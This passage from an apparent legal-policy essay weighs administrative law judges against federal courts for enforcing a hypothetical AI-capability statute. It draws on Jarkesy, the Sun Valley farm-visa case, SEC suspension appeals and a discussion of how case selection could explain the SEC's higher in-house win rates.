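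A Commerce ALJ would probably know no more about machine learning than a district judge. Uyeda and Marinaro suggest giving ALJs help from specialists whom the agency keeps separate from enforcement. Federal judges can get similar help by appointing their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to pay for neutral experts, but it does not by itself settle whether an ALJ or a judge should decide.

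Consistency is a better argument for an agency. The SEC's commissioners publish reasoned opinions that guide the whole industry, while a jury usually announces only who won. Two developers with nearly identical models could get opposite verdicts, and a third developer could not learn the threshold from either one. It helps if the judge asks the jury to answer specific questions, but the answers do not bind anyone outside the case. But an agency's reading of the law may change with the President, now that he can dismiss the people who adopt it.

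The argument about cost is strongest in programmes with many small cases. The Labor Department told the Supreme Court that in-house decisions are "an efficient mechanism" for policing its farm visa programme, according to AM 1380 The Answer's *Supreme Court to hear migrant farm worker case*. Klar's *Noncitizen Farm Workers and Visa Enforcement Collide at SCOTUS* reports that the programme brings in nearly 400,000 workers a year.

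Sarah Harris's warning about under-enforcement carries less weight for AI, because only a few companies train models near any plausible threshold and one jury trial a year would not overwhelm the government. Each trial would be expensive, but a contested hearing before an ALJ would need much the same experts and test results. Her other complaint in *Sun Valley* is more relevant to AI. According to KJZZ, she told the Court that a loss would be bad for the government but "an even bigger deal would be to have a mess". A new AI statute can avoid the mess by naming one forum for each remedy.

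### The case for courts

Kelly (2025) objects in *Jarkesy And the End of Political Adjudication* that in-house enforcement makes the President's employees party, prosecutor, judge and fact-finder at once. Kelly, a former Wisconsin Supreme Court justice, works for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which litigates against agency power. He thinks enforcement cases are the most open to political influence. *Slaughter* makes that concern harder to dismiss, and a life-tenured judge offers protection that the rules an ALJ works under do not.

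An in-house appeal can also leave a company worse off. After the 2008 financial crisis, an SEC ALJ suspended two accountants over a careless bank audit, John Aesoph for a year and Darren Bennett for six months. They had to appeal to the commissioners before they could reach a court. The SEC's enforcement staff responded by asking for suspensions of three years for Aesoph and two for Bennett. The commissioners barred both men permanently, with a right to apply for reinstatement after three years and two years respectively.

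If the ALJ in the example cut the developer's fine to $10 million, the developer would have to risk the other $30 million to get a judge to look at the capability finding. Congress could prevent this by forbidding the Secretary to raise a fine when only the developer appeals.

Discovery is also fuller in court, so a developer could find out, for example, how often the testers reran a test before the model passed. The developer would also have to hand over its own evaluations, and the government might gain more from discovery because the developer holds most of the evidence. The judge would need to seal some of that evidence, since a public trial about dangerous capabilities could reveal how to elicit them.

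### The SEC's win rates

A May 2015 newspaper article reported that the SEC won over 90% of its cases in-house and 69% in federal court. Critics often cite this gap as proof that agencies favour themselves, but the figures do not come from an SEC dataset or a peer-reviewed study, and Uyeda and Marinaro write that there is limited evidence of actual bias.

The SEC was changing where it filed its cases during the years the newspaper counted. It lost six insider-trading cases in federal court in 2013 and 2014, including one against the investor Mark Cuban. In fiscal year 2013 it filed 2% of its insider-trading cases in-house. The share rose to 23% the next year and 35% in the first half of fiscal 2015. The agency denied that the losses had caused the change.

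The whole gap between the SEC's win rates in-house and in court could come from which cases it sends to each. Suppose the SEC wins 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones in either forum. If 90% of its in-house cases are easy, it wins 91% of them. If 35% of its court cases are easy, it wins 69%. These proportions are invented, and if the SEC was sending its harder cases in-house, the actual win rates understate its advantage there.

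The count also covers only ALJ decisions, so a case like John Flannery's, in which the commissioners reversed the ALJ, would count as a loss for the SEC. A fair test would assign similar cases to the two forums at random, which the SEC has never done. An AI office would decide too few cases for even that test to work.
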